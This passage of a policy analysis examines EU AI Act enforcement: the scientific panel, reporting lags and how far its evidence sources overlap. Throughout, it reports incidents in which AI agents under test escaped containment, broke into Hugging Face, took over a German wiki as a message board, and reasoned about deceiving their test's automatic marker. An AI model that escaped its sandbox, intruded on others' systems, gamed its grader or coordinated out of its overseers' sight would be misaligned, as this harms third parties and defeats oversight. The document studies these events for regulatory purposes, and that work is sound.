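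Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" and does not say that the model must be on the market. The panel could therefore try to send an alert about an unreleased model, and the provider would probably challenge any measure that followed. Such a case would be valuable even if the Commission lost, because lawmakers would learn from the judgment where the rule stops.

### A finding that concerns every model

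The EU panel could reach a general conclusion, for example that leading models recognise safety tests so often that a clean result no longer means much. The UN panel came close to this in September 2026, when it questioned whether today's safeguards will work against agents that understand them. If the EU panel established such a conclusion with good evidence, it would seriously undermine the testing premise.

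The finding fits neither ground for an alert. Point (a) requires a concrete risk from a model, but the finding is that nobody can tell which models pose one. Point (b) concerns capabilities, which the tests no longer measure reliably. The drafters would also have to name a provider's point of contact, and there would be no single provider to name.

Panel members could send a separate alert about each leading model. Six alerts would each need a majority, and the AI Office could close them all on the ground that they identified no concrete risk. Officials who had closed six weak alerts might then read the seventh less carefully.

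Advice is a better route than a qualified alert, and it does not carry the alert's deadline. Under Article 68(3), the panel is to help develop methods for evaluating what models can do, and members may take up such a task on their own initiative.

| | Qualified alert | Advice under Article 68(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | Can cover a method, a type of risk or many models |
| Approval | 31 of 60 members | Left to the panel's rules of procedure |
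| Response from the AI Office | Decision within two weeks of a complete alert | No deadline |
| Publication | Unclear | Required, apart from protected information |
| What can follow | Measures against a provider; designation | Changes to the Office's own methods |

The AI Office could use such advice immediately in its own evaluations, for instance by testing models in settings that look like ordinary use. It could not change the duties in Article 55, and the first scheduled review of the whole Act is not until 2029.

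Panel members who wanted lawmakers to hear the finding sooner could ask for a thematic hearing. If at least three members request one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the panel can question outside experts and companies there. The secretariat must publish the conclusions and the participants' names, so members of the European Parliament could read them without waiting for the Commission to forward them.

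## What the EU scientific panel has done since its appointment

The panel has used few of these powers so far, partly because the Commission appointed it late. It was meant to send alerts during the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and Bertuzzi reported that this arrangement was also supposed to encourage companies to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The call for experts closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members eight and a half months later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore could not have sent alerts during the first ten months of the year before enforcement, so the lack of alerts in that period is not evidence about any model or premise.

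Most of the large developers signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

### The members

The regulation that set up the panel reserves at least 80 per cent of the seats for nationals of EU countries and the four members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA): Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Each EU and EFTA country should normally have at least one member on the panel, and no country may have more than three. The list on the European Commission's panel page gives this distribution.

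| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | 17 other EU and EFTA countries | 17 |
| Outside the EU and EFTA | Canada, the UK and the US (two each); Australia, China, Egypt and Ukraine (one each) | 10 |

Liechtenstein is the only one of the 31 countries without a member. Zenner explains that the member states had to approve the regulation and used that power to insist on the quotas. He doubted that every country with a population as small as Malta's or Cyprus's could supply an expert on advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception that lets it appoint no one from a given country, but it did not do so for any EU member state.

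The quotas probably did less harm than Zenner feared, because they apply to nationality, not workplace. Alessandro Abate, one of the three Italians, is a professor at Oxford. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, holds Ireland's only seat and has spent much of his career at Cambridge studying the risks of advanced AI. A small country with one leading researcher abroad can fill its seat well. But for countries without such a researcher, the quota could still have displaced a stronger candidate, and the Commission has not published the names of rejected candidates.

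Alongside the academics, the Commission appointed several of the outside testers Zenner had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study of test awareness in o3, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has a policy background and has led the think tank The Future Society. Yoshua Bengio, who heads the Safety Report and the UN panel, is also a member.

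Outside evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements with developers, so a panel member who works as an evaluator may know something alarming about an unreleased model and be unable to tell the other 59 members.

Abate's position is also awkward, because he now advises the AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts. The Office has made him its Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in testing and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. He has only one of the panel's 60 votes, and the link may help the two bodies understand each other. But if the panel considered an alert about a model that the Office had already examined, he could be judging work he had advised on. He could abstain, although under the majority rule an abstention counts against the alert.

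### Three meetings

In the same notice about the start of enforcement on 2 August, the Commission said the panel had "recently held its first meeting", but gave no date or agenda.

The panel then held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission lists the subjects as incidents of loss of control, the *monitorability* of models, and *recursive self-improvement*. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

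According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the experts raised concerns around this meeting that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. If the last point is right, it is serious evidence against the safeguard premise, because protections that suit one model would become less adequate for its successor. But the panel has not published its evidence for this, and regulators who were not present do not know how many experts agreed or which models they meant.

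On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes an afternoon spent on the scope of the panel's "initial work" in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

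By then the members had served almost a quarter of their two-year terms and were still deciding what to work on. The first area bears directly on the testing premise. None of the five areas concerns the compute threshold, even though the Commission lists compute measurement among the members' fields of expertise. Members may propose further topics, so the panel could still take up the threshold.

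### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's only documented contribution to enforcement is a set of questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them.

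The requests came in two sets. One asked the developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor use after release. The other asked companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second set alone went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen's own figures, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, are about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. These add up to roughly the total that Borak reported, so Mondaq probably mistook the total for the copyright figure.

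Virkkunen said the Office had also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models, because the models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to assess. She was acknowledging a problem with the rules' reliance on testing, and the Office has responded by asking for better tests. According to Constantin, she told the panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

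OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the Office judged insufficient. The Commission says the panel has contributed questions to these requests since 9 October. The requests covered every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Office had already sent requests to both companies when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on 14 October, so either the panel supplied its questions within five days or the Office sent a further round.

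The question asking for every instance is the most useful, whether or not it came from the panel. Public sources record only the escapes that someone disclosed or discovered. With a complete list, the Office could work out what share of escapes became public and how much weight to give a year with few public reports. The companies have good reason to answer accurately because the Commission can fine them for false or incomplete replies. Outsiders will probably not see the list, and if the usual limits on access apply, neither will most of the panel.

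### No published alert or opinion

As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published a qualified alert, an opinion or its rules of procedure. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists none of them, and its account of the November meeting reports none. The panel could have sent an alert in confidence, or adopted rules without publishing them.

The AI Office already knew about the most obvious subject for an alert. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. An alert would have given the Office little new information, but it would have started the two-week period for a decision. On 31 July officials were still saying they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". A complete alert on 2 August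 would have required a decision by 16 August, ten days before the first reports of any request.

As far as is publicly known, the members have chosen to work through the Office's own requests instead of using their separate power to issue alerts. This is reasonable for a new body because officials can use a good question immediately, and a badly supported first alert would damage the panel's standing. The drawback is that the Office decides which of the panel's questions to ask and what the public learns about the answers.

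### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Both incidents happened before the models had reached the market, so the requests have started an argument about whether the Act applies to them, which is the first real test of the market-entry premise.

The case against the Commission rests on the Act's text, including the research exemption in Article 2(8). The duties in Article 55 begin only when a model is placed on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into a company's systems is not a product supplied to that company. Barry Scannell,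 a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, reads the text the same way but considers the result a flaw. He and three other members of the Parliament say that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", which leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. As a negotiator, he has some authority on what the legislators meant. He also wants the EU to revive its shelved liability rules, so a gap in the Act helps his argument.

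The Commission replies that a model's effects matter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. Both positions depend on an effect in the EU, though Regnier's sounds broader. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

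The Act gives the Commission some support. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet has left the laboratory. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Act also imposes at least one duty during development. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its guidance on enforcement. This shows that the legislators did not want officials to ignore a model until its release, but a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to prevent harm.

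Scannell and Benifei have the better argument on the law's wording. The Commission's best argument rests on the law's purpose, which EU judges also consider. The Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address, and it would be odd to require providers to guard against that risk only after the stage at which it first materialised.

A court may never have to decide whether the Commission's wider reading is correct. Both companies have other models on the EU market, and the Commission can ask how they comply with Article 55 for those models, including about their security practices and risk assessment, even if the model that escaped was never for sale. The Commission would need its wider reading only to punish the escape itself. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission about a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. That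 is weak evidence that the company accepts the Commission's view, since filing a report is easier than arguing about whether one is required.

The incidents count against the market-entry premise even if the Commission is right, because the Act became enforceable only after the agent had escaped. The Commission could answer that the threat of a fine for an escape, up to 3 per cent of turnover, gives companies a reason to build better test environments, whatever the Act requires before release. Liability law prevents accidents in the same way, and this argument might support part of the premise. But the threat works only if companies expect to be fined, and for now their lawyers can tell them that they probably won't be.

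Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that the Act requires developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that EU cybersecurity and data protection laws also apply. The premise may still hold for the risk that a company sells an unsafe model, but the incidents are evidence about models that cause harm before anyone can buy them.

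### Staff, access and time

The AI Office needs staff to use even its clear legal powers. AFP puts the Office's staff at about 125. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández gives a June total of 140, including 40 who worked on AI safety. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38 people, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. These figures are inconsistent, perhaps because they count vacancies or contractors differently. If about 40 people work on safety, the Office has about four for each of the ten or so companies that received its safety questions. Benifei and Pandit both consider the Office badly understaffed.

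In the months before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. More staff would therefore not have solved the problem with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried European governments that year. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model while the Commission was still waiting for Mythos. Regnier promised that the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. AFP reports that the EU took months to test Mythos, following American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same thing could happen again.

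A European power to demand access is less useful if American law restricts what the company may hand over. An alert from the panel would not help, because the Commission would have to rely on the same power to follow it up. During such a delay, the Commission has to judge the model on its developer's documents and on tests by others, and it most needs evidence about the newest models.

The panel adds expertise to the Office but little labour, because most members have full-time university jobs. If each of the 60 gave two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, roughly the work of six or seven full-time staff, or little more than one person for each of the five work areas. The panel can review the Office's methods and tell it which questions to ask, but it could not continuously test every leading model.

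The Commission's willingness to act may matter as much as its capacity. The same EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. If so, the Commission would find it easier to act on an alert about a small European developer than on one about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are more likely to warrant an alert.

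## How long evidence takes to reach a regulator

Even a larger and bolder AI Office would have to wait for evidence. That wait, the lag, has four parts with different causes:

- *Recording lag* is the time from an event to the first record of it, such as a security alert or a new row in a database.
- *Analysis lag* is the time from that record to the point at which someone understands what happened.
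- *Publication lag* is the time from then until outsiders can read the analysis.
- *Response lag* is the time from publication to an official act, such as a request for information or a change to a threshold.

A legal duty to report incidents can shorten publication lag, but it doesn't help when a company's own staff misread an alert.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally make models refuse such work and ran the tests in a closed environment without open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

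The table counts days from 13 July, when the break-in ended. The last two rows assume that both publications keep to their 2026 dates.

| Day | Date | Step | Who decided on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible | Hugging Face, voluntarily |
| 7 | 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely cause and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI, voluntarily |
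| 8 | 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | OpenAI, voluntarily |
| 44 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | OpenAI, which voluntarily gave the outside researchers access |
| 70 | 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief on loss of control | The panel, using voluntary disclosures |
| 88 | 9 October | The EU panel holds a special meeting | The Commission |
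| 133 | 23 November | The EU panel holds its next regular meeting | The panel and the AI Office |
| About 205 | Early February 2027 | Next International AI Safety Report | Its writers |
| About 274 | Mid-April 2027 | Next AI Index | Stanford HAI |

Starting the count on 13 July makes OpenAI look faster than it was. Its agents had already got onto the internet without permission by 26 May, and a team inside the company noticed at about that time. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days rather than seven to recognise what its agents had done. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop, and the break-in began two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

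The evidence was in OpenAI's logs for much of that time. The company later found that the models had written openly, in their reasoning, about trying to deceive the test's automatic marker. But as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, being able to detect bad behaviour in one record is different from getting an alert when there are millions.

Hugging Face analysed its side of the attack in hours instead of days by using AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but these blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. They still did not know whose agents had attacked them until 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI's agents had saved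 turned out to match ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI published a short account the next day, but the full reports took another 36 days. It had asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June.

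Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Hjalmar Wijk is also one of the 60 experts on the EU panel, and he had published on the break-in 44 days before the panel met to discuss it.

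Response lag was probably the longest of the four. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before going public, so the Commission must have heard within about a day of OpenAI's own finding. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, and they concerned developers' practices in general.

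The Office sent OpenAI formal questions about the incidents themselves at most 85 days after OpenAI's first account. Euronews reported the questions on 14 October, and officials may well have asked informally sooner. The formal questions were the first documented step in the case that OpenAI could not lawfully ignore.

It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to tell the Commission at all. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Küsters thinks the break-in probably falls outside this duty because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch, a member of the EU panel, and Hannes Bastians conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents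 may not be. Even where the duty applies, "undue delay" gives a company more room to argue than California's 15 days.

### Incidents that took longer to surface

The Hugging Face case moved quickly because the victim noticed the attack and both companies chose to publish. Two other cases involving OpenAI's agents took much longer. In one, agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The story was public by 7 September, 119 days after the activity began and about 67 days after it ended.

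Outside researchers also revealed the other case, reporting on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. A week after the researchers' account, the Commission said it knew of the case but had received no formal report.

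News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. The Next Web reported that it had, but the Commission's spokesman, quoted by ABC Color, confirmed only that OpenAI had sent "an incident report". Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and not about the wiki. Euractiv's account is more specific and probably right, so the filing that might suggest OpenAI accepts the Commission's view of the law probably concerns Hugging Face.

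Known incidents also make the lag look shorter than it is. An incident that nobody has found yet has no publication date, so it is left out of any average, even though its lag is already longer than most. If OpenAI's agents had used a site that no researcher examined, the Commission might still not know.

### How gradual changes reach the slower reports

The time a trend takes to reach policymakers can be measured from the dates of the results that reveal it. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. Bengio and colleagues included the August figure in the first Key Update on 15 October, so it took between six and eleven weeks to reach policymakers in that form.

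The AI Index took longer to report a coding result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the Index published the model's score on SWE-bench Verified about five months later, on 13 April 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark's faults.

More than ten months after METR published its faster growth estimates in January 2026, no edition or Key Update of the Safety Report appears to have included them.

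These delays matter more when the indicator changes quickly. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by about 55 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it grows by about 20 per cent during a five-month delay. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.4-fold in the same period.

The next table estimates the lag for each source. Most entries are only a rough guide because they depend on one or two examples with known dates. Several sources analyse and publish in one step. The last column is nearly empty because officials seldom disclose what evidence prompted them to act.

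| Source | Recording | Analysis | Publication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model records | Up to two weeks for major releases, sometimes months for others | Months, or never, for training compute | One day | No dated example |
| METR's time horizons | Before release for GPT-5.6 Sol | Within weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol | Same month for GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-5.5 still missing in August 2026 | No dated example |
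| OECD incident monitor | Four days after Hugging Face's disclosure | Software writes the summary | Same day | No dated example |
| AI Index | Depends on other databases | 3 to 15 months for an incident in 2025, including publication | Two months after its last data from Epoch AI | No dated example |
| International AI Safety Report | Depends on published research | Up to 10 months for the 2026 edition | Two months after the evidence cut-off | No dated example |
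| Key Updates | Depends on published research | 6 to 11 weeks, including publication | Part of the same step | No dated example |
| UN panel | Depends on published research and disclosures | 26 days after the main reports on the break-in, including publication | Part of the same step | No dated example |
| EU panel | Depends on companies, the AI Office and members' own tests | 88 days to a meeting on the break-in | No published opinion yet | Two weeks for a decision on a complete alert, so far untested |

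### Testing the pace premise

A simple test of the pace premise is how much the time horizon grows between reviews. If it doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows eightfold in a year (three doublings) and 4,096-fold in four years (twelve doublings). The table repeats the calculation with METR's fastest and slowest estimates from January 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in five months | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
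|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 3.3 times | 17 times | About 87,000 times |
| Four months | 2.4 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 175 times |

A yearly report falls further behind than the one-year column shows, because its evidence predates its publication. The 2026 Safety Report's evidence was two months old when the report came out, so after a year the evidence will be 14 months old. If horizons double every four months, they will grow elevenfold in those 14 months.

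These figures assume a constant doubling time, which nobody can check that far ahead. The longest horizon that METR's current tasks can measure reliably is about sixteen hours. At the four-month rate, that would become about 65,500 hours after four years. This is 33 years of full-time work, and no evaluator could time people on tasks of that length. Growth could slow if companies run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the horizon would grow 175-fold between reviews held every four years.

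Risk does not grow in proportion to a model's time horizon. In METR's original formula, each doubling of the horizon adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success on a given task. If a model with Claude Opus 4.5's curve gained an eightfold longer horizon and kept the same slope, its chance of completing an eight-hour task would rise from 43 to 72 per cent, and of completing a 40-hour task from 22 to 49 per cent. Its chance on a seven-minute task would rise only from 90 to 97 per cent, so if the dangerous task is short, most of the danger existed before the horizon grew.

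Other factors can limit risk. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, and defenders can use better models too. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that the net effect of better models on the balance between cyber attack and defence was unclear.

Risk can also grow faster than the horizon. METR measures the horizon by giving one model one task at a time, but at Hugging Face many agents shared credentials and methods through a message board. An agent could start from what another had discovered, and a single agent's horizon doesn't measure that advantage.

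The arithmetic counts heavily against the pace premise for rules that fix a number, such as the compute threshold, or list particular abilities. A delegated act can take six months to come into force after the Commission decides on it, and at the four-month doubling rate the horizon would change 2.8-fold in that time. The arithmetic counts less against broad duties. An obligation to assess and reduce systemic risks can stay appropriate as models change, as long as the people enforcing it keep their tests up to date. The Hugging Face case points to a different weakness in those duties, which is when they begin. A faster review would help with that only if lawmakers used it to change the starting point.

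### The case for slower sources

Unchecked warnings reach officials sooner but include more false alarms. Suppose a monitor records 300 incidents a month, and three bear on a regulatory premise. If it flags 90 per cent of those three and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, officials receive about 18 warnings a month, of which fewer than three are right. If someone first checks each warning and removes 95 per cent of the false ones, almost four in five of those left are right. For an office with about 40 people working on safety, the checked list is far more useful, even if it arrives weeks later.

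The first accounts of the break-in were true but could still mislead. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether the attackers had used a commercial model with its protections defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. An official reading this would have suspected criminals and counted the case against the safeguard premise. Five days later the break-in turned out to be a developer's own test, which made it evidence mainly against the market-entry premise.

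The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from the news, was fast but incomplete. Its 20 July entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), did not identify whose agent was responsible. Its 21 July entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model that did most of the damage. Software wrote both summaries. Both entries describe the same break-in, so anyone counting entries would count it twice.

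Developers also revise their accounts. OpenAI (2026) first described the stronger model as "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to market. A week later it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters to whether the AI Act applied. News coverage at the end of July still described a single rogue agent, but OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August showed many agents working together. A regulator who had issued a rule on individual agents before then would have missed the message board.

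Slower reports also have more authority. A government that backs the International AI Safety Report will find it harder to dismiss one of its findings as a single laboratory's opinion. A company that challenges a new threshold in court will attack the evidence for it, and a report that many experts have reviewed will be harder to discredit than a blog post. This argument is strongest for changes to the law, which bind every provider and are slow to reverse. It is weak for a request for information, because a mistaken request takes up some of a company's staff time and the Office can drop the matter.

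Some delays do not make evidence more reliable. The UN panel released its brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, according to UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026), a copy of the panel's press release, so the diplomatic calendar may have influenced the date. The UK AI Security Institute published thorough tests of Claude Mythos's hacking ability six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. The institute could do this because it had skilled staff and Anthropic cooperated voluntarily.

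METR and Redwood's researchers likewise needed only six days on site, although writing and checking their report took longer. Much of the delay in getting good evidence therefore comes from waiting for access. The AI Office can legally demand access, at least to models on the European market, and could check a developer's first account within weeks if it used that power early.

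## What the sources share and which premises they leave untested

Officials can check a developer's account against other sources only if those sources got their evidence elsewhere, and often they did not. The AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel all rely heavily on Epoch AI, METR or the developers, so a claim that appears in all three may come from a single measurement.

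### Where the same figures reappear

The dependence is easiest to trace in the AI Index because it credits a source under each chart. In the first chapter of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI credits Epoch AI for 20 of the first 29 charts, which range from the number of notable models to the power used by data centres.

Some figures in the compute charts may be Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, as Stanford HAI notes in a footnote. The charts group models by sector or country, not by method of estimation, so readers can't tell from them which figures were estimated this way. A plot of these figures against benchmark scores could therefore partly reproduce the relationship Epoch AI used to make the estimates.

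Bengio and colleagues took the Safety Report's charts of training compute and company revenue from Epoch AI, and its chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete from METR. The report's chart comparing models with human experts on knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons combines results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their own models.

Bengio and colleagues also say that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A summary box projects a 125-fold increase by 2030, and a later page projects roughly 3,000-fold. Both projections appear to apply the fivefold rate, over three years (125-fold) and five years (3,125-fold), so if the rate is wrong, both are wrong.

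When a source revises a figure, the reports that repeat it keep the old one. The February 2026 Safety Report says that the best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, which fits METR's estimate for GPT-5 before METR enlarged its task suite.

Evidence on safeguards depends on developers in the same way. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the safeguards would be stopping about 93 per cent of single attempts. AI developers reported the underlying attack rates.

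### Who works on more than one source

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. The UN panel's members elected him and Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Several other people are credited in more than one source.

| Person | AI Index 2026 | Safety Report 2026 | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | – | Chair | Member |
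| Maksym Andriushchenko | – | Chapter lead | Member |
| Charlotte Stix | – | Writing group | Member |
| Fredrik Heintz | – | Senior adviser | Member |
| Nestor Maslej | Affiliated researcher | Core writer | – |
| Raymond Perrault | Co-chair | Informal reviewer | – |
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | Provided Epoch AI's data | Informal reviewer | – |

Andriushchenko and Maslej also wrote for the second Key Update, but Stix did not. Maslej contributed to five of the AI Index's nine chapters, according to Stanford HAI. At least ten of the 60 names on the European Commission's list of panel members also appear in the Safety Report's credits. Six of them, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, were informal reviewers.

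The sources also draw on some of the same institutions. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's preliminary report. It also supplied five of the 14 people in the Safety Report's secretariat.

Overlap in people between the sources matters less than overlap in data. Bengio has one vote among 60 on the EU panel, and ten members could not pass an alert that needs 31. Overlap in people matters most when those people also produced the evidence. Stix and Marius Hobbhahn, both members of the EU panel, work at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded and which helped to produce the study of test awareness in o3. If the panel advised the AI Office that models recognise safety tests, the Office should check whether the advice relied on that study before treating the advice as a second finding.

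### What a second report is worth

In the earlier example, a regulator starts out 80 per cent confident in a premise. One finding that is five times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true lowers that confidence to about 44 per cent, and a second, independent finding of the same strength lowers it to about 14 per cent. A second report of the first finding should leave it at 44 per cent, but officials often cannot tell whether a report contains a new finding or repeats an old one.

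A rough model can estimate how much a second report adds when it may not be independent of the first. Suppose that each source, investigating independently, would report the finding half the time if the premise were false and a tenth of the time if it were true. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that the second report just repeats the first. If the premise is false, the second report will agree with the first 60 per cent of the time (20 per cent through repetition, plus half of the remaining 80). If the premise is true, it will agree 28 per cent of the time. The second report is therefore only about twice as likely if the premise is false, rather than five times as likely, as it would be if the sources were certainly independent.

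| Chance that the second report repeats the first | Confidence in the premise after both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 44% |

The second report loses much of its value as evidence if there is even a small chance that it repeats the first. An official who is 90 per cent sure that the two are independent should still end up at 22 per cent, not 14, so tracing a figure to its origin is worth an afternoon. Likewise, three reports that a safeguard works are little better than one if all three cite the developer's own test.

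Agreement among experts can also mean that the evidence is good, since people who study the same sound evidence should reach similar conclusions. Few people have tested leading models for dangerous abilities, so any competent panel will recruit from the same small group. An official who dismissed every finding from overlapping experts would lose much of the best-informed opinion available.

To tell sound agreement from repetition, an official can ask who first measured the thing and whether anyone has reached the same answer by a different method. METR's finding that time horizons are growing exponentially does fairly well on this test. The reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian reused METR's data, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is a partly independent check. Experts therefore have good grounds for agreeing that AI is improving quickly on tasks a program can grade. They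 have much weaker grounds for any agreement about real work, because neither time horizons nor the Epoch index is a good guide to it.

Officials can also check whether bodies with overlapping membership ever change their conclusions. The UN panel expressed much more concern about loss of control in September 2026 than the Safety Report did in February, even allowing for their different definitions. The two texts would probably have differed less if Bengio's own views had determined both.

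### Which premises the sources can test

In the next table, *direct* means the source has published an observation of what the premise describes. *Indirect* means it has published something related that should slightly change a regulator's confidence in the premise. *None* means it has published nothing known to be relevant to the premise. The marks do not show whether the evidence is original.

| Premise | Epoch AI | METR | AI Index | Safety Report and Key Updates | UN panel | EU panel |
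|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Indirect: compute and general ability, but not danger | Indirect: ability of leading models, without their compute | Indirect: small biology models that beat larger ones | Indirect: gains from inference-time compute | None: its brief concerns control | None: compute is not among its five work areas |
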